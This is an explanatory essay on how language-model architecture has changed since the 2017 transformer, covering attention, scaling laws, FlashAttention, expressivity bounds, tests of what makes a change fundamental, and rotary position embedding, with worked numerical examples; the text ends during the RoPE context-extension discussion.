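# How much the architecture of language models has changed since the 2017 transformer, and whether RoPE and LoRA count as fundamental changes

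## The 2017 transformer and how it works

A diagram of a large language model from 2026 looks much like one from 2019, but few of the parts are the same. The question is how much these replacements have changed the architecture overall, and whether any of them is fundamental. The two test cases people most often raise are rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes word order, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a finished model using few computing resources.

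A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Nearly all large language models descend from the transformer, a neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The machine-learning writer Raschka (2025) compared GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 and found their structure surprisingly similar, apart from what he called minor refinements to position encoding, attention and the activation function. More refinements have followed. According to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model of late 2026, uses two new kinds of attention that GPT-2 lacked, one in 69 layers and the other in 24.

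### One token through the decoder

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation. Its encoder processed the source sentence, and its decoder produced the translation one token at a time. Today's language models descend from the decoder.

Suppose the output so far is "the cat sat". To process "sat", the model first looks it up in a learned table that holds a vector of 512 numbers for each of about 37,000 tokens. It then multiplies the vector for "sat" by √512 to get the token's embedding.

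The embedding carries no trace of where the token stands, and attention, the operation that comes next, is a weighted average, which comes out the same in whatever order its terms stand. So the network adds a second vector of 512 numbers that depends only on position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the token's place in the sequence and i numbers the 256 sine-cosine pairs. The fastest pair repeats about every six tokens and the slowest about every 60,000. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because the signal at position pos + k is a fixed linear function of the signal at pos, which they thought would make relative distances easy to learn. They also tried learning one vector per position, and the results on sentence-length text were nearly identical. Learned vectors scored 25.7 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation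 overlaps with human ones, and sinusoids scored 25.8.

Attention then moves information between tokens. The network multiplies the vector for each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each of 64 numbers. It takes the dot product of the query for "sat" with the key of every token so far, divides each result by √64, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The output for "sat" is the average of the values under those weights. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V gives the formula at the centre of the paper, with d for the length of a key:

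Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For example, suppose each value has two numbers and each key has four, so √d = 2. Let the query for "sat" be (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (4, 0) |
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 4) |
| sat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.85, 3.15), which is mostly the value of "cat". Without the division by 2, "cat" would get 87% of the weight instead of 67%. The effect is much stronger with longer keys. If the components of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at d = 64 scores of plus or minus 8 are typical and the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. Its gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the model's weights, then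 become tiny. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did badly, so they divided the scores by the square root of d.

The decoder sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. During training, this mask keeps the prediction at each position from depending on the tokens after it.

The transformer runs eight of these operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own three matrices. It joins their outputs, of 64 numbers each, into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies that by another learned matrix. Eight heads can draw on different tokens for different purposes, whereas a single head averages everything into one mixture. In the original experiments, which held computation constant, a model with one head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and a model with 32 very small heads also scored lower.

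What the heads produce does not overwrite the vector for "sat". The network adds it to that vector, through a residual connection, and then normalizes the sum:

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the 512 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The same wrapper goes around every sublayer. In the 2017 decoder the next sublayer was a second attention step, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder, which brought in the source sentence. After it comes the feed-forward network, which works on each token separately:

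FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward network uses one matrix to expand each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero, and uses a second matrix to shrink the result back to 512. The zeroing step is the activation function, and without it the two matrices could be combined into one. In a layer with one attention step and these sizes, the feed-forward network holds two thirds of the weights.

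The base model's decoder has six such layers. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector for "sat" by the transpose of the embedding table to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

### What recurrence cost

Before 2017 the usual network for text was the long short-term memory (LSTM). It is a recurrent network, which goes through a text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size forward. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, give its update as

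new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

output = o × squash(new memory)

Here squash is a function that keeps the memory within bounds, and the gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the memory reaches the output. The weakness is that each step's gates depend on the previous step's output, so the thousandth step cannot start until the 999th has finished. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) shows that recurrence itself does not require this wait, because a standard parallel algorithm can compute the whole chain if the gates depend only on the current token.

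The transformer went further and removed recurrence. During training the whole text is available, so the network can compute queries, keys and values for every position at once, and the mask lets it make all its next-token predictions in a single pass. Graphics processors are very good at the large matrix multiplications this requires. For a text of n tokens, Vaswani and colleagues calculated that a recurrent layer needs on the order of n sequential steps, while an attention layer needs a constant number. Attention also connects any two tokens in one step, whereas in a recurrent layer a signal between the ends of the text must persist through n updates.

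The drawback is that attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. This was a good trade-off for sentences with fewer tokens than the network's width of 512 numbers, but it is a poor one for long documents. The speed-up also did not extend to generation, because the model still has to produce each token before it can start on the next.

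The larger of the two 2017 models trained for 3.5 days on eight processors and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. It used an estimated one-eighth or so of the training computation of Google's earlier recurrent system, an ensemble of several models that scored 26.3. Transformers later outperformed LSTMs in large-scale language modeling.

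### From translation to GPT-2

The largest change between the 2017 transformer and GPT-2 was the removal of the encoder. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018) joined input and output into one sequence with a separator between them, and trained the decoder alone to predict each next token. This cut the number of weights almost in half and worked better on long inputs. The version with an encoder did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of input and failed to learn at 2,000, while the decoder alone kept improving up to 4,000, where the processors ran out of memory.

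OpenAI took over this design for its first GPT model, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* in 2018. They replaced the sinusoids with learned position vectors and the hard cut-off at zero with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape that lets small negative values partly through. A year later GPT-2 moved the normalization, as Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). A GPT-2 layer comes down to two lines, which RStudio's *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (2023) sets out as code:

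x ← x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))

x ← x + FFN(LayerNorm(x))

The 2017 transformer normalized every vector after each residual addition. The pre-norm order normalizes only the input to each sublayer, so the residual path through the network consists only of additions, apart from one extra normalization near the end. This makes deep stacks train more stably.

| | Transformer (2017, base) | GPT (2018) | GPT-2 (2019, largest) |
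|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | encoder and decoder | decoder only | decoder only |
| Normalization | after each sublayer | after each sublayer | before each sublayer |
| Positions | sinusoids | learned vectors | learned vectors |
| Activation | cut-off at zero | GELU | GELU |
| Layers | 6 + 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Width | 512 | 768 | 1,600 |
| Context in tokens | sentence pairs | 512 | 1,024 |

With 1.5 billion weights, GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of its predecessor, but the two models differed in few other ways. GPT-2 is the usual baseline for comparing later architectures, and later models have replaced almost every part of its design except the decoder-only structure.

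### Training, loss and computation

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes a large body of general text and an optimizer adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token. Fine-tuning trains those weights further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The first GPT was fine-tuned separately for each task. Post-training is the broader term for everything developers do to the weights after pretraining, including fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely.

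The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 4 in this example. Validation loss is the loss on text kept out of the training data, so memorizing the training text does not help.

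Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that most of the field still uses. For a network with N weights, excluding the embeddings, processing one token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. The largest GPT-2 has roughly 1.47 billion such weights, so training it takes about 9 billion FLOP per token. The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with earlier keys. For GPT-2 at its full 1,024 tokens, this comparison adds only about 5%, but at 100,000 tokens, by the same formula, it would take about five times as much computation as everything else combined.

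Long texts also take a lot of memory. Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change as a model generates new tokens, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. For each token, the largest GPT-2 would store a key and a value, each 1,600 numbers long, in each of its 48 layers, for a total of 153,600 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache would take 0.3 gigabytes for a full context and 31 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Raschka notes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that by 2026, with models reasoning at length and working through long tasks, the size of this cache had become one of the main constraints on new designs.

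The last tool is the power law that relates loss to computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is training computation, A a constant and L∞ a floor that no amount of computation gets below. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found α of about 0.05, for models of the best size for their budget, over eight orders of magnitude of computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) arrived at much the same exponent from a different set of models. The law is a fit to data and its slope differs between experimental regimes; *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for it an open question.

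With an exponent of 0.05, loss falls slowly as computation grows. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. A design that lowers the loss by 1% is therefore equivalent to training with 22% more computation, so an architectural detail described as unimportant may still matter. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the shape of a transformer has very little effect, partly because a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer shape. If the gap was the full 3%, closing it by computation alone would take about 1.8 times as much.

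## What makes a change architectural, and what would make it fundamental

A network's architecture is the computation it performs from input to output, apart from the learned values of its weights. Strictly, this includes the width and number of layers, but most people treat those as settings of a design. Most researchers would therefore say that GPT-2, with its 48 layers, shares an architecture with a network of 6 very wide layers that performs the same kinds of operations. One of the harder cases below depends on this convention.

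A training change alters the data, objective, optimizer or schedule used to set the weights, but not the computation the model performs with them. An efficiency change reduces the time, memory or money needed to get a result. It can be an architectural change, a training change or neither.

| Change | Alters the architecture? | Alters the training? | Lowers cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors instead of sinusoids | yes | no | no |
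| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | no | yes | no |
| Attention heads that share keys and values | yes | no | yes |
| Smaller network, more data, same budget | only in size | yes | yes |
| New tokenizer | only in the size of the embedding table | yes | often |
| FlashAttention | no | no | yes |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post of February 2026, classifies changes differently, with separate groups for the core learning algorithm, methods that make long contexts practical, hardware-specific optimizations, better data, and changes whose benefit is something other than efficiency. This classification works well for estimating how much cheaper training has become, but less well for judging how far the network has changed, because it puts a new optimizer and a new activation function in the same group.

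### FlashAttention and tiling

FlashAttention is the clearest case of a large improvement that doesn't change the architecture. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that graphics processors often spend more time moving numbers than calculating with them. The A100, a common processor at the time, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processing units also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is roughly ten times as fast. Standard attention software computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the full matrix of scores to main memory. It then reads the matrix back to apply the softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those in again to average the values. At 100,000 tokens, the matrix has 10 billion entries per head.

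Tiling avoids this by cutting the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit on the chip. The obstacle is the softmax, since each weight depends on a sum over all the tokens. The solution is to keep a running maximum m of the scores and a running sum ℓ of their exponentials, and to rescale both whenever a new block arrives:

m_new = max(m, m_block)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) · ℓ + e^(m_block − m_new) · ℓ_block

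The weighted sum of the values gets the same rescaling. In the earlier example, "the", "cat" and "sat" had scores of 0, 2 and 1 and values of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). If the first block holds "the" and "cat", its maximum is 2, its sum is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135, and its weighted values add up to (0.54, 4). The second block holds only "sat", so its maximum is 1, its sum is 1, and its weighted values are (2, 2). Multiplying the second block's sum and weighted values by e⁻¹ and adding them to the first block's gives a sum of 1.503 and weighted values of (1.28, 4.74). Dividing the weighted values by the sum gives (0.85, 3.15), exactly the answer the ordinary method gave, without having to hold all three scores in memory together.

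Dao and colleagues proved that the algorithm always returns the same output as standard attention. On a medium-sized GPT-2, it did more arithmetic than standard attention (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) because it recomputes scores during training instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The extra memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the arithmetic still grows with the square of that number.

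A developer can therefore train a model with one method and run it with the other without changing its weights. The equality assumes exact arithmetic, but real processors round, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses failures of low-precision training with FlashAttention. Rounding problems like these come from the software and the chip, as does much of the speed. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the gains the third version of FlashAttention gets from 8-bit numbers are unavailable on older processors.

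### Data ratios, tokenizers and memory savings

By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, training 10 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes as much compute as training 5 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Developers chose better between such pairs after the 2022 correction known as Chinchilla scaling, which changed the size of the networks they trained. This would be an architectural change if size counted as architecture, but the usual convention treats it as a training change because both networks in a pair run the same operations in the same order. It is also an efficiency change, and the saving continues after training because a smaller network takes less compute to run.

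A tokenizer is harder to classify. It splits the text before the network receives it, so it is part of data preparation. But a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, and the number of tokens determines how much work the network does. *Transformer++*, a web essay on the current recipe for language models, gives a figure of about 25% for the improvement in compression from newer tokenizers. If a text takes 20% fewer tokens, the feed-forward networks do 20% less work on it and the number of comparisons between tokens falls by 36%. A new tokenizer changes none of the network's operations, so "training change" is the better label, though an imperfect one.

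Sharing keys and values between attention heads is an architectural change, although Raschka describes it as mainly a workaround for efficiency. In grouped-query attention, four heads might use only two sets of keys and values, which halves the KV cache. Two heads that could once match their queries against different features of the same token now have to use the same keys. Whatever the designer's motive, a change is architectural if the same weights no longer give the same output, and here the old weights do not even fit the new model.

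### Whether the network can compute something new

People who argue about whether a change is fundamental often have different tests in mind, and at least five are in use. The most mathematical is the expressivity test, under which a change is fundamental if it alters which functions the network can compute.

The main result here comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another however much hardware works in parallel. TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and each gate can check whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1.

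Suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the number of bits in each value grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of tokens. Two token vectors together then hold some 2c · log n bits, for a constant c, so there are only about n^(2c) different pairs of vectors. A circuit can store the attention score of every possible pair in a lookup table of depth 3. Adding up n weighted values takes threshold gates, again at constant depth. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so a second table can replace it. A transformer of L layers therefore fits into a circuit of depth

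3 + (9 + 2s)L

where s is the depth of the adding circuit. Nothing in this expression grows with the length of the text.

TC0 includes multiplying, dividing and sorting integers, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. What it excludes depends on unproved conjectures. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, then no such transformer can always determine whether a given grammar generates a given string. If TC0 is also smaller than NC1, whose circuits may deepen with the logarithm of the input's length, then no such transformer can always do a much simpler task, working out where each of five cups ends up after n shuffles. According to *M$^2$RNN* (2026), this task is as hard as anything in NC1, and tracking chess moves or evaluating programs is at least as hard.

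Most specialists believe these conjectures, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August. AI systems have since produced many theorems in this area, but none of the 40 theoretical computer science groups in *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of results as of October 7, has a title about separating TC0 from either class.

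The bound also concerns only inputs that grow without limit, so a transformer may still solve these problems at the lengths people use. It covers a single pass through the network, and a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can exceed it. The bound also depends on the numerical precision assumed. With a constant number of bits, the class shrinks to AC0, and circuits in this class cannot determine whether most of their inputs are 1. With unlimited precision, transformers can simulate any computer.

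The proof is so general that a new activation function, position encoding or formula for the attention score normally changes only the entries in the lookup tables. Such a change can still be extremely useful, because expressivity concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, not whether training will find that setting or how much data and money the search will take. For example, moving the normalization before each sublayer made deep stacks easier to train without taking them out of TC0.

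The test works well for separating such changes from some recurrent layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7 billion weights in which three quarters of the layers replace attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent update. Such layers can track shuffles that fixed-depth transformers cannot, if the conjecture about NC1 holds. But the test can also mislead. The team doubled one coefficient in the update, from β to 2β, because this enlarges the set of functions the layer can compute, yet few engineers would call that a fundamental redesign. Merrill and colleagues also concede that it is not obvious why solving formal puzzles should raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, and they develop a separate theory to explain it.

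### Scale, removal and feasibility

The scaling test looks at training cost instead. A change passes if its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for a given performance, grows as training gets larger. Suppose that the loss of the old design, measured above the same floor, falls as A · C^(−α), and that of the new design as B · C^(−β). To match the new design at computation C, the old one needs (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α) FLOP. The gain is therefore

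(A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

With equal slopes this is a constant. With a steeper slope for the new design, the advantage compounds as budgets grow.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the standard example. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an experiment in which the transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it grew roughly as the 0.4 power of computation. This fits the common view that the transformer was a fundamental change. But correcting the ratio of data to weights, which isn't an architectural change, also gave a gain that grew with scale. The test also requires measurements at several sizes, and small runs can be a poor guide to large ones. The LSTM runs in the experiment used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the researchers extrapolated the gain to 10²³ FLOP, more than a million times as much.

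The removal test is more practical. It counts a component as fundamental if leading models cannot drop or replace it without a substantial loss. The 2017 transformer's sinusoidal position encodings clearly fail this test, since learned position vectors did almost exactly as well. But replacing one encoding with another does not show that a transformer can do without any information about order.

The timing of a removal can also make its result misleading. Merrill and colleagues used RoPE for most of Olmo Hybrid's training, then removed it before extending the model to long texts. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, the version without RoPE scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 76.9 for a version that kept it. But the model had already learned with RoPE, and the team suspects that the recurrent layers supply the order of the tokens in its place. We therefore can't infer much from this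 result about a model that has never had RoPE, or one that has only attention.

Engineers tend to care most about the feasibility test, which a change passes if it makes possible a model size, context length or use that was out of reach before. Mixture-of-experts layers do well on this test. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so at 2 FLOP per weight it needs about an eighteenth of the computation per token that a network of the same size using all its weights would need.

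FlashAttention also passes, so the feasibility test doesn't reliably identify architectural change. Dao and colleagues used it to train the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a task where the model must determine whether a path joins two points in an image given as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. It got 61.4% right, where guessing gives 50%. A processor with more memory could also pass the feasibility test. What is feasible depends on the hardware and budget available at the time, so a result that needs a special method now may not need one later.

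### Replacing the organizing idea

Under the replacement test, a change is fundamental if it discards a design's organizing idea, but not if it only refines a part. In *Architectural Innovation*, a study of industrial innovation, Henderson and Clark (1990) objected to the usual division of innovations into incremental and radical ones. They proposed asking separately whether an innovation overturns the core concepts behind the components and whether it changes the links between the components. Each of the four combinations of answers has at least a loose counterpart in the history of language models.

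| Type | Core concepts | Links | Henderson and Clark's example | Counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | kept | kept | a better blade for a ceiling fan | GELU instead of a cut-off at zero |
| Modular | overturned | kept | digital instead of analog dialing in a telephone | a recurrent layer in the place of an attention layer |
| Architectural | kept | changed | a portable fan instead of a ceiling fan | normalization before each sublayer instead of after |
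| Radical | overturned | changed | central air conditioning instead of fans | the transformer instead of the LSTM |

Henderson and Clark call a change "architectural" when it links familiar components in a new way. Machine-learning researchers use the word for any change to the network's computation, so all four rows of the last column are architectural in that sense. Henderson and Clark considered even relinking significant. Their example is Xerox, which invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers but took almost eight years to answer rivals' smaller machines and lost half its market share in that time.

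The test works well for the 2017 transformer, because Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence, which had been the organizing idea of language networks. It works poorly for gradual change, because a design can lose every original part without any single replacement counting as a break. The result also depends on how one states the organizing idea. Olmo Hybrid abandons it in three quarters of its layers if the idea is attention over all earlier tokens, but keeps it throughout if the idea is a stack of blocks that first move information between tokens and then process each token separately. Henderson and Clark called their own distinctions "matters of degree" and warned against sorting the world neatly into four categories.

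These tests differ enough that a change often passes some and fails others. Mixture-of-experts layers pass the feasibility test but fail the expressivity test, because the choice of experts depends on one token's vector and so fits into a lookup table. They also leave the organizing idea in place. The transformer passes on scaling, feasibility and replacement, but its result on expressivity is mixed. It is better at recalling and copying from long texts, but it gave up the step-by-step updating that lets a recurrent network follow the cups. If expressivity were the only test, it would be doubtful whether the transformer, the most important change in the field, was an advance.

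### One design polished, or a new one

Raschka asked in 2025 whether language models had seen groundbreaking changes or whether developers were "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". The decoder, the residual path and the alternation of attention with feed-forward networks have all survived since GPT-2, which supports the second view. Henderson and Clark would call this a dominant design, a set of basic choices that engineers stop revisiting. Carmakers, for example, settled on the gasoline engine and then improved it without reconsidering the choice for each new model. The TC0 bound also supports the second view, because the usual refinements do not extend what the network could in principle compute.

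The opposing view is that enough refinements add up to a different architecture. The essay *Transformer++* credits its title to Gu and Dao, who used the term for the improved transformer recipe of the time in their 2023 paper on Mamba, a recurrent network. The essay lists ten ingredients, and its stated rule was to include whatever at least three of five strong open models of 2024 had adopted.

Only four of the changes on the essay's list have solid support. FlashAttention and a better optimizer are not architectural changes, the 2017 transformer already tied its input and output embeddings, and GPT-2 already normalized before each layer. In the essay's own table, the use of normalized queries and keys is not confirmed for any of the five models, and there is no row for a small correction to the softmax. The remaining four changes are a form of RoPE, smaller sets of keys and values, a simpler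 normalization and a gated activation function. All five models have all four, which is good evidence of a new standard recipe. It is more doubtful whether that recipe is a new architecture. According to the essay, many of the changes make models much cheaper to run without improving absolute performance much.

The polishing view therefore seems stronger for the models of 2024. It is harder to defend for hybrids, which replace attention itself in some layers. Supporters of the two views can agree on every technical detail and still disagree about whether the design lies in the arrangement of the blocks or in the operation inside them. Merrill and colleagues describe hybrids as "a fundamentally different architecture", though they built theirs from Olmo 3, an ordinary transformer, by replacing three of every four layers and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

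## Rotary position embedding (RoPE)

RoPE is one of the most widely adopted changes to the transformer since 2017. All five open models from 2024 in the *Transformer++* essay use some form of it. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position before the network compares them. This adds no learned weights, but it is still an architectural change because the same weights give different outputs with and without it.

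### Position before RoPE

The texts "dog bites man and" and "man bites dog and" contain the same words in different orders. Without position information, the query for "and" is compared with the same four keys in both texts, so attention computes the same scores and averages the same values. In an encoder, where every token attends to every other, this is true in every layer, so the network treats a text as a bag of words, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*.

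The 2017 transformer and GPT-2 both solve this by adding a vector for the absolute position to each token's embedding. The 2017 transformer computes these vectors from sinusoids, while GPT-2 learns them in a table of fixed length, which has no vector for token 1,025. Both methods also mix position with content. If the network adds position vectors p and r to token vectors x and y, the attention score contains four products: x with y, x with r, p with y, and p with r. The model has to learn from this mixture that "two tokens back" means the same thing at position 10 as at position 500.

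Relative encodings put the distance between the tokens directly into the score. T5, a Google model of 2019, adds a learned number that depends only on distance:

score = q · k + b(m − n)

Here m is the query's position, n is the key's position, and all distances beyond a threshold share one value of b. This method works well, but Kazemnejad and colleagues cite a measurement in which it made training and running a model take almost twice as long.

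ALiBi, a slightly later rival of RoPE, replaces the learned table with a fixed penalty:

score = q · k − s(m − n)

With a slope s of 0.5, the attention score of a token ten places back drops by 5, which cuts the token's weight before rescaling to less than 1% of what it would otherwise be. ALiBi, which the open model BLOOM used, therefore has a built-in bias toward recent tokens.

### Rotating queries and keys

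Jianlin Su proposed RoPE in blog posts in early 2021 and then, with colleagues, in the paper *RoFormer*. The research group EleutherAI explained the derivation to a wider audience the same year in *Rotary Embeddings*. It starts from a requirement. The network should apply some function f to each query and key, using its position, so that the score depends on the two vectors and the distance alone:

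f(q, m) · f(k, n) = g(q, k, m − n)

The numbers in a vector can be grouped into pairs, each representing a point in a plane with a length and an angle. The dot product of two points depends on their lengths and the difference between their angles. If f keeps each pair's length and adds an angle φ(m) at position m, the difference between the angles of a query at position m and a key at position n changes by φ(m) − φ(n). This change must depend only on m − n, so each step to the next position must add the same angle, θ. If position 0 adds nothing, φ(m) = mθ.

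So the network has to rotate each pair by an angle proportional to its position. With R(α) for the matrix that rotates a point by α,

R(α) = [cos α, −sin α; sin α, cos α]

the score for one pair is

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it, and the angles of successive rotations add up. Multiplied out, the score is

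(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos((m − n)θ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin((m − n)θ)

The positions appear only as a difference.

For example, suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0), θ is 0.5 radians, and the query is at position 5 and the key at position 3. Then suppose both move 100 places later, to positions 105 and 103.

| Vector | Position | Angle in radians | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 5 | 2.5 | (−0.80, 0.60) |
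| Key | 3 | 1.5 | (0.07, 1.00) |
| Query | 105 | 52.5 | (−0.62, 0.79) |
| Key | 103 | 51.5 | (0.33, 0.94) |

The rotated vectors look quite different after the move, but the dot product is cos(1.0), or about 0.54, in both cases.

RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, so it affects how much weight an attention head gives each token but not the information the head takes from that token. The model applies the rotation in every attention layer, whereas the 2017 transformer added its position signal once, to the input embeddings.

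RoPE's idea is close to that of the sinusoids. The fixed linear function that relates the sinusoidal signals at two positions is a rotation of each sine-cosine pair. The 2017 design added these pairs to the token's vector, whereas RoPE multiplies the query and key vectors by the rotation.

### Fast and slow pairs

A single rotation speed would not be enough, because the angle repeats after every full turn. RoPE therefore gives each pair its own speed, on the same kind of scale as the sinusoids. For a head with 128 numbers, and so 64 pairs, the speeds are

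θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/128), for j = 0 to 63

The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, completing a turn about every 6 tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens. Fast pairs help distinguish a token from its immediate neighbours. Slow pairs hardly turn over a few hundred tokens, so they let a head match content at almost any distance.

Together, the pairs tend to favour nearby tokens. If a query and a key match exactly and all 64 pairs have the same length, the score falls to 97% of its maximum at a distance of 1, 67% at 10 and 48% at 100. But trained heads need not use the pairs equally. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that some heads rely on very slow pairs, where distance has little effect, and others on fast pairs, which make them strongly favour recent tokens.

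### Early tests

EleutherAI compared RoPE with GPT-style learned vectors and T5's relative encoding in models of two sizes. The smaller models had 125 million weights and trained on OpenWebText2, a collection of web text. The larger ones had 1.4 billion and trained on the Pile, a more varied dataset. The table gives the validation loss.

| Position encoding | 125 million weights, about 30 billion tokens | 1.4 billion weights, about 8 billion tokens |
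|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5 relative encoding | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| RoPE | 2.759 | 2.173 |

RoPE lowered the loss by 1.8% compared with learned vectors in the smaller model and by 3.0% in the larger one. At the larger size, training converged about 30% faster than with learned vectors and 10 to 20% faster than with T5's encoding. With optimized software, the rotations added 1 to 3% to running time. These are good results for a change with no learned weights. But the larger model was trained on 8 billion tokens, fewer than six per weight, which is a short run by later standards. Its results are therefore better evidence of the speed of early training than of the final loss.

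The RoFormer paper's own results were more mixed. According to the survey *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a transformer with RoPE beat the original at translation, and RoPE sped up the pretraining of a model like BERT, Google's 2018 encoder. After fine-tuning, the RoPE model clearly outperformed BERT on three of six tasks.

*Gradient Update #1*, a newsletter from The Gradient, remarked at the time that "such a small change" very rarely brings such large improvements. Google soon used RoPE in PaLM, and Meta used it in LLaMA. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data.

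### Stretching the context

The RoPE formula gives an angle for any position, so a model can in principle process texts longer than those it trained on, but in practice it fails on them. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a RoPE model with about a billion weights on 1,024 tokens of code at a time, and its perplexity rose sharply on longer inputs.

The slow pairs are a likely reason. In a model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair of a 128-number head never turns by more than about 14 degrees between a query and a key. At 8,192 tokens it turns by as much as 54 degrees, and training has never adjusted the weights for such angles. The fastest pair doesn't have this problem because it makes more than 300 full turns within 2,048 tokens.

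Position interpolation, a method from 2023, divides all positions by a constant. Stretching a context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens means dividing by 4, so position 8,000 becomes position 2,000 and every distance falls within the range seen in training. But this also shrinks the angle between neighbouring tokens in the fastest pair from 1 radian to a quarter of a radian, so the model needs some further training to adapt to the compressed scale.

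Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) reduced this extra training with *YaRN*. It compresses the slow pairs, which would otherwise reach unfamiliar angles, and leaves the fast pairs unchanged because they distinguish neighbouring tokens. On LLaMA models, YaRN needed a tenth of the tokens and 40% of the training steps that earlier methods did. The extended models also handled texts longer than those in the extra training.

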